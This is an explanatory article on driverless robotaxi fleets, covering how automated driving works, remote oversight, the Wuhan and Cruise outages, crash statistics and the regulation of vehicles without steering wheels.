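# Driverless vehicle fleets on public roads: why regulators worry and how people can oversee them

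## What does it mean for a fleet to have no driver?

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that a company runs on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. Most are robotaxis, cars that passengers summon by phone, but companies also test driverless lorries, minibuses and delivery vans. An automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) defines an ADS as the hardware and software that can together perform all of the driving on a sustained basis, even if only under set conditions. SAE International is an engineering standards body, and lawmakers and companies in many countries use its terms.

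Driverless ride services are new. California let companies test self-driving cars with a driver on board from 2014 and without one from April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered rides without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. By late 2026 passengers could also hail a driverless car in several Chinese cities, in Dubai and in Abu Dhabi, while services in European cities were mostly still trials. Most developers do not yet offer driverless rides. In June 2026, 36 companies held a Californian permit to test with a person at the wheel, and only six had received one to test without.

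### A trip from request to drop-off

A robotaxi passenger enters a destination in an app, and the operator's dispatch software, not the ADS, picks a car. SAE International (2016), in an earlier edition of its definitions, placed decisions about whether, when and where to travel outside the task of driving. The ADS then drives the empty car to the pick-up point. It locates the car on a detailed map, uses cameras and other sensors to find and classify nearby objects, plans a path, and steers, brakes and accelerates to follow it. It repeats this cycle many times a second while the car is moving.

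At the pick-up, the ADS must find a legal place to stop at the kerb close to the passenger. *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*, in Global Times, describes a first-time passenger waiting outside an underground station in Yizhuang, on the edge of Beijing. Her phone showed that the car had arrived, and the robotaxi pulled over. Once she was aboard, it merged back into traffic, with the steering wheel turning in front of an empty seat. During the ride, the ADS responds to signals, pedestrians and other traffic. At the destination, it looks for another place to stop. After the passenger leaves, it drives to the next request or back to a depot.

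No step in that sequence needs a person as long as nothing unusual happens. When something unusual does happen, the engineering vocabulary becomes useful.

### The driving task and its limits

The driving task, which the standards call the "dynamic driving task", includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road in real time. It also has two less obvious parts, both listed in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026): planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, and making the vehicle noticeable when necessary, for example with its lights or horn.

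No current system can perform this task everywhere a human driver can. Each ADS therefore has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one system that might suit traffic jams on freeways and another that might suit a single neighbourhood in good weather. California requires manufacturers to tell its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the ODD of their vehicles. The service area that passengers see in the app shows only the geographic limits of an ODD, so a street inside that area can still fall outside the ODD in heavy snow.

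Sooner or later a car develops a fault or reaches the limit of its ODD. SAE International calls the response the fallback. Either a person or the ADS continues the driving task, or the vehicle comes to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. The movement towards that state, such as pulling over, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International noted in 2016 that driving and fallback are separate abilities, and a system that can drive may not always be able to perform the fallback.

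A minimal risk condition is the lowest-risk state the car can still reach, which may not be safe. With working sensors and brakes, the car may reach a side street, but after a serious failure it may stop where it is. California's regulations of April 2026 also require manufacturers to describe how the car would come to a controlled stop if the ADS cannot manage even the fallback. If a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot go on until a person drives or retrieves it, the event counts as an immobilisation, and the company must report how many minutes it lasted.

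SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the differences between Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises it constantly. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, but a person in the car must take over promptly when the system requests it. At Level 4, the ADS also responds to its own failures and to leaving its ODD, so nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Commercial robotaxis operate at Level 4.

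The levels describe whichever feature is engaged at the time, not the car. Private owners of Tesla's Model Y use it with a driving feature that they must supervise, but Tesla also runs Model Ys as robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. A police officer, or anyone else on the street, therefore cannot tell from a car's model who is responsible for watching the road.

### The people behind an empty seat

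"Driverless" means that no one is in the driver's seat, but it is a poor guide to how many people attend to the car. SAE International advises against the terms "unmanned" and "self-driving". In Nashville, the ride-hailing company Lyft maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars, and it opened an 80,000-square-foot depot there in October 2026. Lyft earns a fee for each car available for service, as Sriram reported in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. Chinese operators have removed the safety driver, a trained person who can take over the driving, from their robotaxis and monitor the cars remotely instead. City News Service, in *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*, gives this as one reason that individual cars there have begun to cover their running costs. Operators save money by needing fewer people per car, and they would save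 more if they needed none.

Some of these people can affect how the car moves. SAE International added terms for them only in 2021, a change it announced in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The definitions turn on who performs the driving task:

- Remote assistance means that a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS keeps driving. Shi and colleagues give the examples of identifying an object, interpreting another road user's hand gesture and authorising a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed.
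- Remote driving means that a person performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. This person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle.

Before a person can advise or drive a car remotely, they must receive data from it and judge what the data mean. Shi and colleagues therefore treat this remote monitoring as a precondition rather than a third form of remote operation. The data can be almost anything, from the car's location to a picture of its surroundings, so a company that says it monitors its fleet may not have anyone looking at the road ahead of a particular car.

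Some remote commands are neither advice nor steering. A remote employee may order a car to make a safe stop, release it to set off again or switch off its automated driving system (ADS). Because these commands override the ADS, some researchers have proposed a separate category for them, called remote intervention. Definitions also differ on where a remote driver may be. SAE International's definition allows the driver to sit inside the vehicle, away from the driver's seat and its controls, while several other bodies require the driver to be outside.

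For a passenger in difficulty, the number of staff matters less than whether one of them can act in time. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a system failure in Wuhan, China, stopped many cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Two accounts from that evening show how much the response can vary within one fleet. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger whose car stalled after a turn. The screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button in the roof. An employee answered within about ten or fifteen seconds, explained that there was a network fault and offered a refund. The door button worked, and the passenger walked away.

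Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That passenger reached customer service only after dialling more than 20 times, and the rescue staff were still slow to arrive. Both reports rely on passengers' accounts, so we can't tell from them how common either experience was. Even in the better case, the employee could only talk, and the car stayed where it was.

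### Who runs the fleets

Waymo has the largest fleet in the United States. It had around 4,000 cars on the road in early November 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, and it served 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). The cars are unevenly spread. Bloomberg estimated in September that there were more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Such growth also requires more remote staff, as Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

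Tesla's fleet is harder to count. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced tracker that put it at more than 1,300 vehicles on 2 December 2026, most of them in Texas and Florida. Yet a week earlier, Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas state register alone, with service in eight cities. More than half were Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. At the start of December, Cybercabs carried passengers only in Austin and Dallas.

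The mismatch is most likely because companies register cars before they put them to work. Teslarati, in *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, and Waymo's figures suggest the same. Waymo had 1,321 vehicles on the Texas register in mid-November, but Bloomberg's September estimates for its four Texas cities total only about 500. Growth over those ten weeks will explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The tracker's figure is therefore the better guide to Tesla's working fleet, although volunteers can miss cars.

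Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel and with seats that face each other. It has carried the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025. In November 2026 it began offering rides in Santa Monica to employees and their friends and families, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). It has begun in Atlanta on similar terms. In the summer of 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, granted Zoox an exemption that lets it charge for rides. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which is a legal limit and not the size of the fleet, according to *Zoox Becomes First Steering-Wheel-Free Robotaxi to Charge for Rides* (Torres, 2026).

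Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. In October, Baidu (2026) put the service's reach at 30 cities worldwide, including places such as London and Hong Kong where it was only testing. Baidu's quarterly results gave the total distance driven, more than 390 million kilometres, but not the number of cars. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives the often repeated figure of more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, but this dates from before the failure of 31 March. Apollo Go suspended its service across the city the next day. It resumed in August in only three outlying districts, and in one of them users waited a long time after ordering without getting a car.

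The International Energy Agency estimates that there are about 8,000 robotaxis in 20 cities worldwide, as the Greek outlet Dnews reported in *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* in November 2026. The city count must be too low, since Waymo's 15 cities, the five Chinese cities the article names for Apollo Go, and the two in the Gulf already add up to 22. The vehicle count is plausible as an order of magnitude, and would make Waymo's vehicles roughly half of the world's fleet.

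### The driver as the person the law addresses

Traffic law developed around a person in the driver's seat. The state could test that person before issuing a licence, fine them for an offence and take the licence away after a serious one. A police officer could walk up to the window, ask what had happened and give an instruction. This did not guarantee good driving, but it meant that every moving car had one identifiable person in it who had to answer for how it was driven.

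California requires anyone who tests an automated car to have training on the vehicle, three years of driving experience and no drink- or drug-driving offence in the past ten years. They must also never have caused a collision that seriously injured or killed someone. When the driver's seat is empty, these requirements apply to nobody. Since 2026, a Californian officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can write a notice to its manufacturer, but no one at the roadside can explain the manoeuvre or promise not to repeat it. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, and the company then has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has flagged a danger of injury.

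In the United States, federal rules govern the vehicle and state rules govern its operation on the road. NHTSA, a federal agency, therefore opened the September 2026 inquiry into how Tesla had certified the Cybercab, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. California's DMV, a state agency, barred Waymo from the state's freeways that November.

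## Why does a fleet worry regulators more than a single car?

Human drivers mostly fail independently of one another, as when one falls asleep at the wheel, and a city's police, ambulances and tow trucks can handle a small, steady number of these failures. The cars in a driverless fleet run copies of the same software, exchange data with the same servers and often rely on the same mobile network. A fault in any of these can disable many cars at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A regulator may therefore worry about a fleet even when satisfied with each car in it.

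### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars on the road, and each stalls once per 1,000 hours on average, at random and independently of the others. The city can expect an average of one stall an hour. The number of stalls in a given hour follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, so the probability of exactly *k* stalls is 1/(e × *k*!), where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × ... × *k*.

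Since *k*! grows very quickly, large clusters almost never happen. The city would see five or more stalls in the same hour about once every eleven days, and ten or more about once in a thousand years. The probability of 100 or more in a given hour is near 4 in 10¹⁵⁹. For comparison, the universe is about 10¹⁴ hours old. (This count lets one car stall repeatedly. If the 100 stalls must involve 100 different cars, the probability is smaller still.)

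Now suppose that the cars cannot drive without a shared server, and that the server fails once in ten years. When it does, all 1,000 cars stop at once, which independent faults would never cause in practice. Over ten years, independent faults cause about 87,700 stalls and the server failure adds 1,000, or roughly 1%. Anyone who looked only at the number of stalls per hour would struggle to tell this fleet from one without a shared server.

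Real fleets fall between these cases, because a car may need its server for some tasks and not for others. The shared cause can also lie outside the company, as when a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of Waymo's cars in December 2025. The driving software can also be the shared cause, because it tends to make the same mistake in every car that meets the same situation. Near Burlingame, three Waymos drove into the same closed construction zone. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* lists this incident among those that led to the state's freeway ban.

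The harm can also grow faster than the number of cars. The minimal risk condition assumes that a car is less dangerous when it moves less. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this depends on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. Traffic can usually flow around one stopped car, and one recovery worker can fetch it. But a hundred stopped cars need a hundred retrievals at the same time, on roads the cars have blocked.

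### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The failure of Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan is the clearest case so far, though the police have confirmed only part of the story. In a notice early on 1 April, they said the emergency line had received reports since about 8:57 the previous evening of Apollo Go cars stuck in the road. Officers and company staff went to the scene. The police provisionally attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said all passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

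The notice did not give the number of cars that had stopped. *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reported that no official announcement had given a number of vehicles or passengers. The figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. An Associated Press report carried by The Republic (2026) attributed "more than 100" to the police statement itself, probably by merging the statement with the officer's figure. Other estimates range from 80 to several hundred.

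The best-supported figure is about 100 cars. If Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, as Singh reported, this was at most a tenth of them. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the rest were parked or kept driving, so it is also unclear how widely the fault had spread.

Videos showed cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing on main roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered around them. Some had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Many reports described the passengers as trapped. The doors could be opened, according to the officer in the video, but the traffic kept people inside.

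One of them, a 26-year-old livestreamer who gave his name as Luka, told Bloomberg that his car stopped on an expressway about 15 minutes into the trip. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) carries his account. He needed more than a dozen calls over half an hour to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, and they arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out, nearly two hours after he got in.

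Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, tells a similar story about a passenger called Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute journey on the Third Ring Road also took almost two hours. Lu said the car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The company offered him free travel and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each. The two stories differ on how the car finally moved, but they overlap enough that both reporters may have interviewed the same man. The widely repeated claim that people waited up to two hours may therefore rest on the accounts of only one or two passengers.

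Reports also conflict on whether other vehicles hit the stopped cars. The police notice, as relayed by the press, mentioned no collisions. Infobae's *China prepara una reforma vial con reglas específicas para los vehículos autónomos* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish agency EFE, said there had been no accidents. But Wang describes videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes a driver on the elevated Dongfeng Avenue who came upon a stopped robotaxi and could not avoid it. The crash badly damaged the front of his Tank 300, an off-road vehicle, and the authorities reportedly held both sides liable. The videos and the specific location make it likely that some collisions happened. EFE may have taken the police's "no injuries" to mean "no accidents".

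The cause is still uncertain. In July, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had stopped where they were because they lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform. The article does not give the basis for this claim. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had already judged a broken link between the cars and the company's back-end systems more likely than a fault in the driving software. The messages to passengers fit his view. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue".

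An official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. If the explanation is right, the ADS in each car may have been working normally when the car stopped, so tests of individual cars might never have found the problem. Zhu thought that the cars should at least have pulled over to the roadside.

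Chinese authorities treated the outage as a problem for the whole industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that they suspended new permits for every company and told cities with robotaxi programmes to review their safety arrangements.

### Cruise's clusters in San Francisco

San Francisco had seen smaller failures of this kind four years earlier. On the night of 18 May 2022, Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while the cars sat in the street. On 28 June, nearly 60 cars lost contact with a company server and stopped over a 90-minute period. Both accounts come from internal documents and messages that Wired magazine obtained and SFist summarised in *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets Far More Frequently Than* (2022).

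People on the street saw only part of the June failure. A bouncer at a bar on Gough Street counted as many as 20 cars, which blocked one junction for about two hours until Cruise's staff moved them, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). Cruise told reporters that an "issue" had caused some of its vehicles to cluster together and that no passengers had been affected, according to SlashGear's *Futuristic Driverless Taxis Are Already Causing Major Issues* (2022). About 40 more cars had failed elsewhere, and only the leaked messages revealed the common cause, a server that connected them all.

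An anonymous Cruise employee also told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's passenger services, that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity". Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic* quotes the employee's letter. One unnamed employee's claim is weak evidence, but two such losses in six weeks make it believable.

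In a third cluster, in August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked two narrow streets in North Beach on a Friday night, one day after the state had approved a large expansion of the service. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise at first blamed a music festival several miles away for overloading the wireless network. Days later, the company said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately obstructed one car, which stopped and waited for advice from a remote employee, and that other Cruise cars then queued behind it. The overloaded network had slowed the remote staff's replies, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). The cars started moving again after about 15 minutes.

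Cruise's revised account, which blamed human interference rather than a connection failure, still describes a common-cause failure. One pedestrian could stop ten cars because the cars had gathered on the same streets, reacted to a blockage in the same way, and needed remote help over the same congested network. Human drivers in that queue might each have decided separately to reverse or turn around. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's governing board, said that however the cars had become stuck, Cruise's remote assistants could not communicate with them in time to move them.

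### Updates and intruders

Operators change how their cars behave by sending them new software wirelessly, so one repair can reach every car within days. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over a software fault that had led some of them to drive into standing water. The recall had to include the others because they shared the software.

A faulty update can spread the same way. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines around the world cancelled flights. A robotaxi company can reduce this risk by updating a few cars and watching them before it updates the rest. This works well for faults that appear at once, but less well for faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as on a flooded road, because the trial cars may not meet those conditions before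 the company updates the rest.

Unlike an outage or a bad update, a deliberate intrusion happens at a moment someone chooses. A random server failure is as likely on a quiet night as during an evacuation, but an attacker could wait for the evacuation. The evidence for this risk consists of research demonstrations and official assessments. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed they could reach an ordinary Jeep over a mobile network and interfere with its steering and brakes. The weakness was not limited to that car, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Those vehicles had drivers who could at least notice that something was wrong. Neither the research nor the recall shows that present-day robotaxis have a similar weakness.

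Governments have taken the possibility seriously. UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to manage cyber-security risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its annex lists threats such as attacks on vehicles through a company's servers, disruption of those servers and misuse of the update process. In September 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned that in an extreme situation a foreign adversary could shut down or take control of all its vehicles in the United States at once. Her department later banned automated driving software with links to China or Russia from new connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

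The ban removes one possible route, but an outsider could still break into an American company's servers. China's draft amendments to its Road Traffic Safety Law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for cyber-security and data security, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). The duty would fall on the companies that control the servers, but the reported provisions set no limit on how many cars one intrusion may affect.

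### What the crash record shows

Companies answer these worries with their crash statistics, and Waymo's are the most impressive. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

The 100 in that comparison is an estimate. Waymo's researchers explain how they calculate it in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier and shorter stretch of driving. They divide the number of crashes in police records for the areas where Waymo operates by the estimated distance that people drive there. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars used. They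 give more weight to the neighbourhoods where those cars do most of their driving, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile.

People do not report every crash to the police, but Waymo must report its own to NHTSA, the federal regulator. The researchers therefore raise the human figure, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This correction favours Waymo, but if the 2026 figure uses the same correction, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's count includes crashes that another driver caused.

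The comparison has two more important limits. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. And 270 million miles is too short a distance for a firm comparison of deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in crashes that killed about three people over that distance.

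For the rest of the industry, outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate because they lack the mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, objects that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles have driven. This gap can hide a bad record. The institute adds that there is no clear standard for which incidents a company must report. Companies therefore report many minor bumps that human drivers would never mention, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Those reports can make a good record look bad.

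Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. But Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data. Without mileage, the accident count would suggest that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so the institute's main objection applies less to Waymo than to its competitors, but it applies fully to broader claims. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, told an APEC gathering in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That ratio means little unless readers know how a crash was defined and what human baseline was used. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports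 that Tony Han, who founded the rival Chinese company WeRide, expects automated vehicles to become ten times safer than humans within a decade. Either Baidu is far ahead of Han's forecast or the two men are measuring different things.

### A good average and a bad night

Waymo's result is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A regulator who kept the cars off the road for fear of a rare outage would have to accept the extra injuries that human drivers cause every day. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, has said that Americans should not be terribly worried about robotaxis and that his agency acts quickly when it sees unsafe behaviour.

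But a crash rate is the number of crashes divided by miles driven, so it is the same whether the crashes happen one at a time or all in one evening. It also leaves out cars that block a road without hitting anything. Waymo's 270 million miles include December 2025, when the San Francisco power cut stopped its cars across the city, and the company's figure is still 82%. The Wuhan outage, with no reported injuries, would have added nothing to an injury-crash count.

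American regulators noticed this gap early. When NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into Cruise that December, it did not know how many of the company's cars had got stuck in traffic lanes. It had learned of several cases from city agencies, press reports and discussions with Cruise. Claims Journal reported that the agency saw a risk that other vehicles would hit the stopped cars and that passengers would be hurt while getting out. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had concluded that stuck cars could raise the risk of a crash, but the incident table in its closing document covers only crashes that involved hard braking.

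The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it knew of no state or federal agency that collected data on the new hazards of driverless operation. California has since filled part of that gap with a rule that requires reports of immobilised cars. Someone can find a common cause in these reports only by comparing their times and checking what the cars had in common.

More driving cannot settle how often fleet-wide failures happen either. A company that doubles its fleet gathers evidence about crashes per mile twice as fast, but it still gets only one year of evidence about its servers each year. If a company has run for six years without a fleet-wide failure, the true rate could still be as high as one every two years, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of years without an event. During those six years the fleet may have grown from 100 cars to several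 thousand, in which case the first failure would stop far more cars than it would have at the start.

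## What is lost when the steering wheel and pedals are removed?

Most American robotaxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, because Waymo fits its automated driving system (ADS) to ordinary cars. Nobody touches these controls on a normal trip, but people use them when a company tests its cars, or when a car gets stuck or has to be taken away. The Zoox vehicle and Tesla's Cybercab have no wheel or pedals, so their makers have had to find other ways to do those jobs.

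### Who uses the controls

During testing, a safety driver needs working controls, which the Zoox vehicle lacks. Zoox therefore tests its automated driving system in converted Toyota Highlanders with an employee on board, according to its *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025). But the Zoox vehicle has identical ends and can drive in either direction without turning round, so the company has to use the vehicle itself to learn how it handles. Tesla can test with its Model Y. Its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* describes the Cybercab as "not typically equipped" with a wheel or pedals, which suggests that a few have them.

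Police officers and firefighters sometimes drive a stuck robotaxi out of the way. *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* describes one emergency call in California, from recordings obtained by TechCrunch. The highway patrol had made all the traffic turn around, but a Waymo couldn't, so one of the company's remote employees asked the dispatcher to have the officers at the scene drive it away. Luka says the police in Wuhan also had to find someone to drive his car.

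Recovery crews also use the controls. MOIA America, a Volkswagen subsidiary, asks crews in its *First Responder Interaction Plan* to take its driverless ID. Buzz van out of autonomous mode and move it manually to a safe place. It also asks them to contact a support specialist every time, so they depend on the company even when the vehicle has a steering wheel. But once the van is in manual mode, anyone who can drive can move it.

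Passengers have the weakest case for keeping the controls, because they may be drunk, asleep or too young to drive, and a Level 4 car does not rely on them to take over. Still, ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) notes that people in a Cybercab have no controls they could use to take over in an emergency.

### Moving a car that has no wheel

An officer who finds a Cybercab blocking a junction is supposed to call Tesla, whose staff will usually try to move it remotely, according to Gizmodo's account of the company's manual. If the car still works, the officer may be able to move it from inside with a hidden joystick on the touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that two enthusiasts found the joystick soon after the launch but could not use it. Tesla's support staff have to unlock it.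 Tesla's rescue sheet requires the person asking for control to be in uniform and permits only a brief move to a safer place. If the car has lost power, crews may have to push it and turn the front wheels by hand.

Zoox gives outsiders less control. Under its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only a remote operator or the company's field crew can switch off autonomous mode. Zoox staff can also drive the vehicle remotely for short distances to recover it.

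If the vehicle cannot move under its own power, a crew has to tow it. The crew first calls Zoox to confirm that autonomous mode is off. It then chocks two wheels, attaches straps to the suspension and puts wheel skates under all four tyres. The crew needs the skates because not even Zoox's field crew can release the parking brake. A winch pulls the 2,650-kilogram vehicle onto a flatbed lorry. Towing it with its wheels on the road would damage it and could overheat its high-voltage system. If no Zoox crew is available, responders may push the vehicle with their bumpers, but this could damage its sensors.

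These procedures may work well enough for one car in normal conditions, but MarketScale, a trade publication, points out that they also have to work during a collision, a power loss or a network outage. A person can often steer and brake a car with ordinary controls after its automation has failed, but can use the Cybercab's joystick only after Tesla's support staff answer a request and unlock it. In a fleet-wide outage, these requests would all arrive at once, possibly over the network that had just failed.

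It then matters a great deal whether the cars leave the traffic lane before they stop. The Zoox vehicle is designed to pull over if it loses its connection, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*. According to the same report, emergency crews could not shut off the vehicle themselves, but Zoox was working on a way for them to do so.

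### What a passenger's stop button does

The Cybercab has a Stop button on the ceiling, between the two dome lights. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, pressing it requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff. Tesla asks passengers to use it only in an emergency.

Unlike a brake pedal, the button only signals the ADS to stop, and the ADS still has to find a place, steer towards it and brake. This is useful to a passenger who feels ill, or who sees from some distance that the car is heading for a flooded street, but it is of little use to one who sees a child step into the road. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second, and the passenger has to reach for the button on the ceiling before the ADS begins to look for a place to stop.

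The button also depends on the ADS, which the passenger may have reason to distrust. If the ADS has misidentified a closed lane as open, the same error may affect where the car pulls over. The button also cannot move a car that has already stopped, as the cars in Wuhan had.

A gentle lift of the Cybercab's door lever opens the door, but a full pull works an emergency mechanical release. According to EVwire, the full pull also ends the trip and makes the car stop in its lane. A passenger needs this if the car is filling with smoke, but on a fast road it would strand them in traffic.

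In a Zoox vehicle, passengers can open the doors from a touchscreen, and two emergency handles release the doors if the normal controls fail. After a crash, a flashing red light marks the handles, and the powered doors keep working for about five minutes, until their small batteries run down. Passengers can also contact the remote centre at any time and ask a person there to stop the vehicle, but that person has to answer and agree.

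### How an American car gets permission

NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet them. No federal official inspects a new car model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA investigates afterwards if a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

These standards assume that a person is driving, as the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argued in its comments on Zoox's application. The braking standard, for example, requires a foot control for the main brakes, so a car without a pedal would fail to comply however short its stopping distance.

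The maker of such a car has four options:

1. It can decide that some requirements do not apply to a car without a driver, and certify the car anyway.
2. It can ask for an exemption for research or demonstrations. NHTSA historically gave these to imported vehicles, including 347 with an ADS between 2016 and 2024, and opened them to American-built vehicles only in 2025.
3. It can apply for a temporary commercial exemption under a regulation called Part 555. This covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, usually for two years.
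4. It can wait for NHTSA to rewrite the standards.

For a Part 555 exemption, the maker must satisfy at least one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption serves the public interest, as the law firm Baker Donelson explains in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox relied on the equal overall safety ground, so it had to show that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met them all.

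Zoox had already tried the first two options. It certified its own vehicle, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023. When Zoox later applied for a demonstration exemption, it maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA read them as requiring hand and foot controls, mirrors and windscreen wipers.

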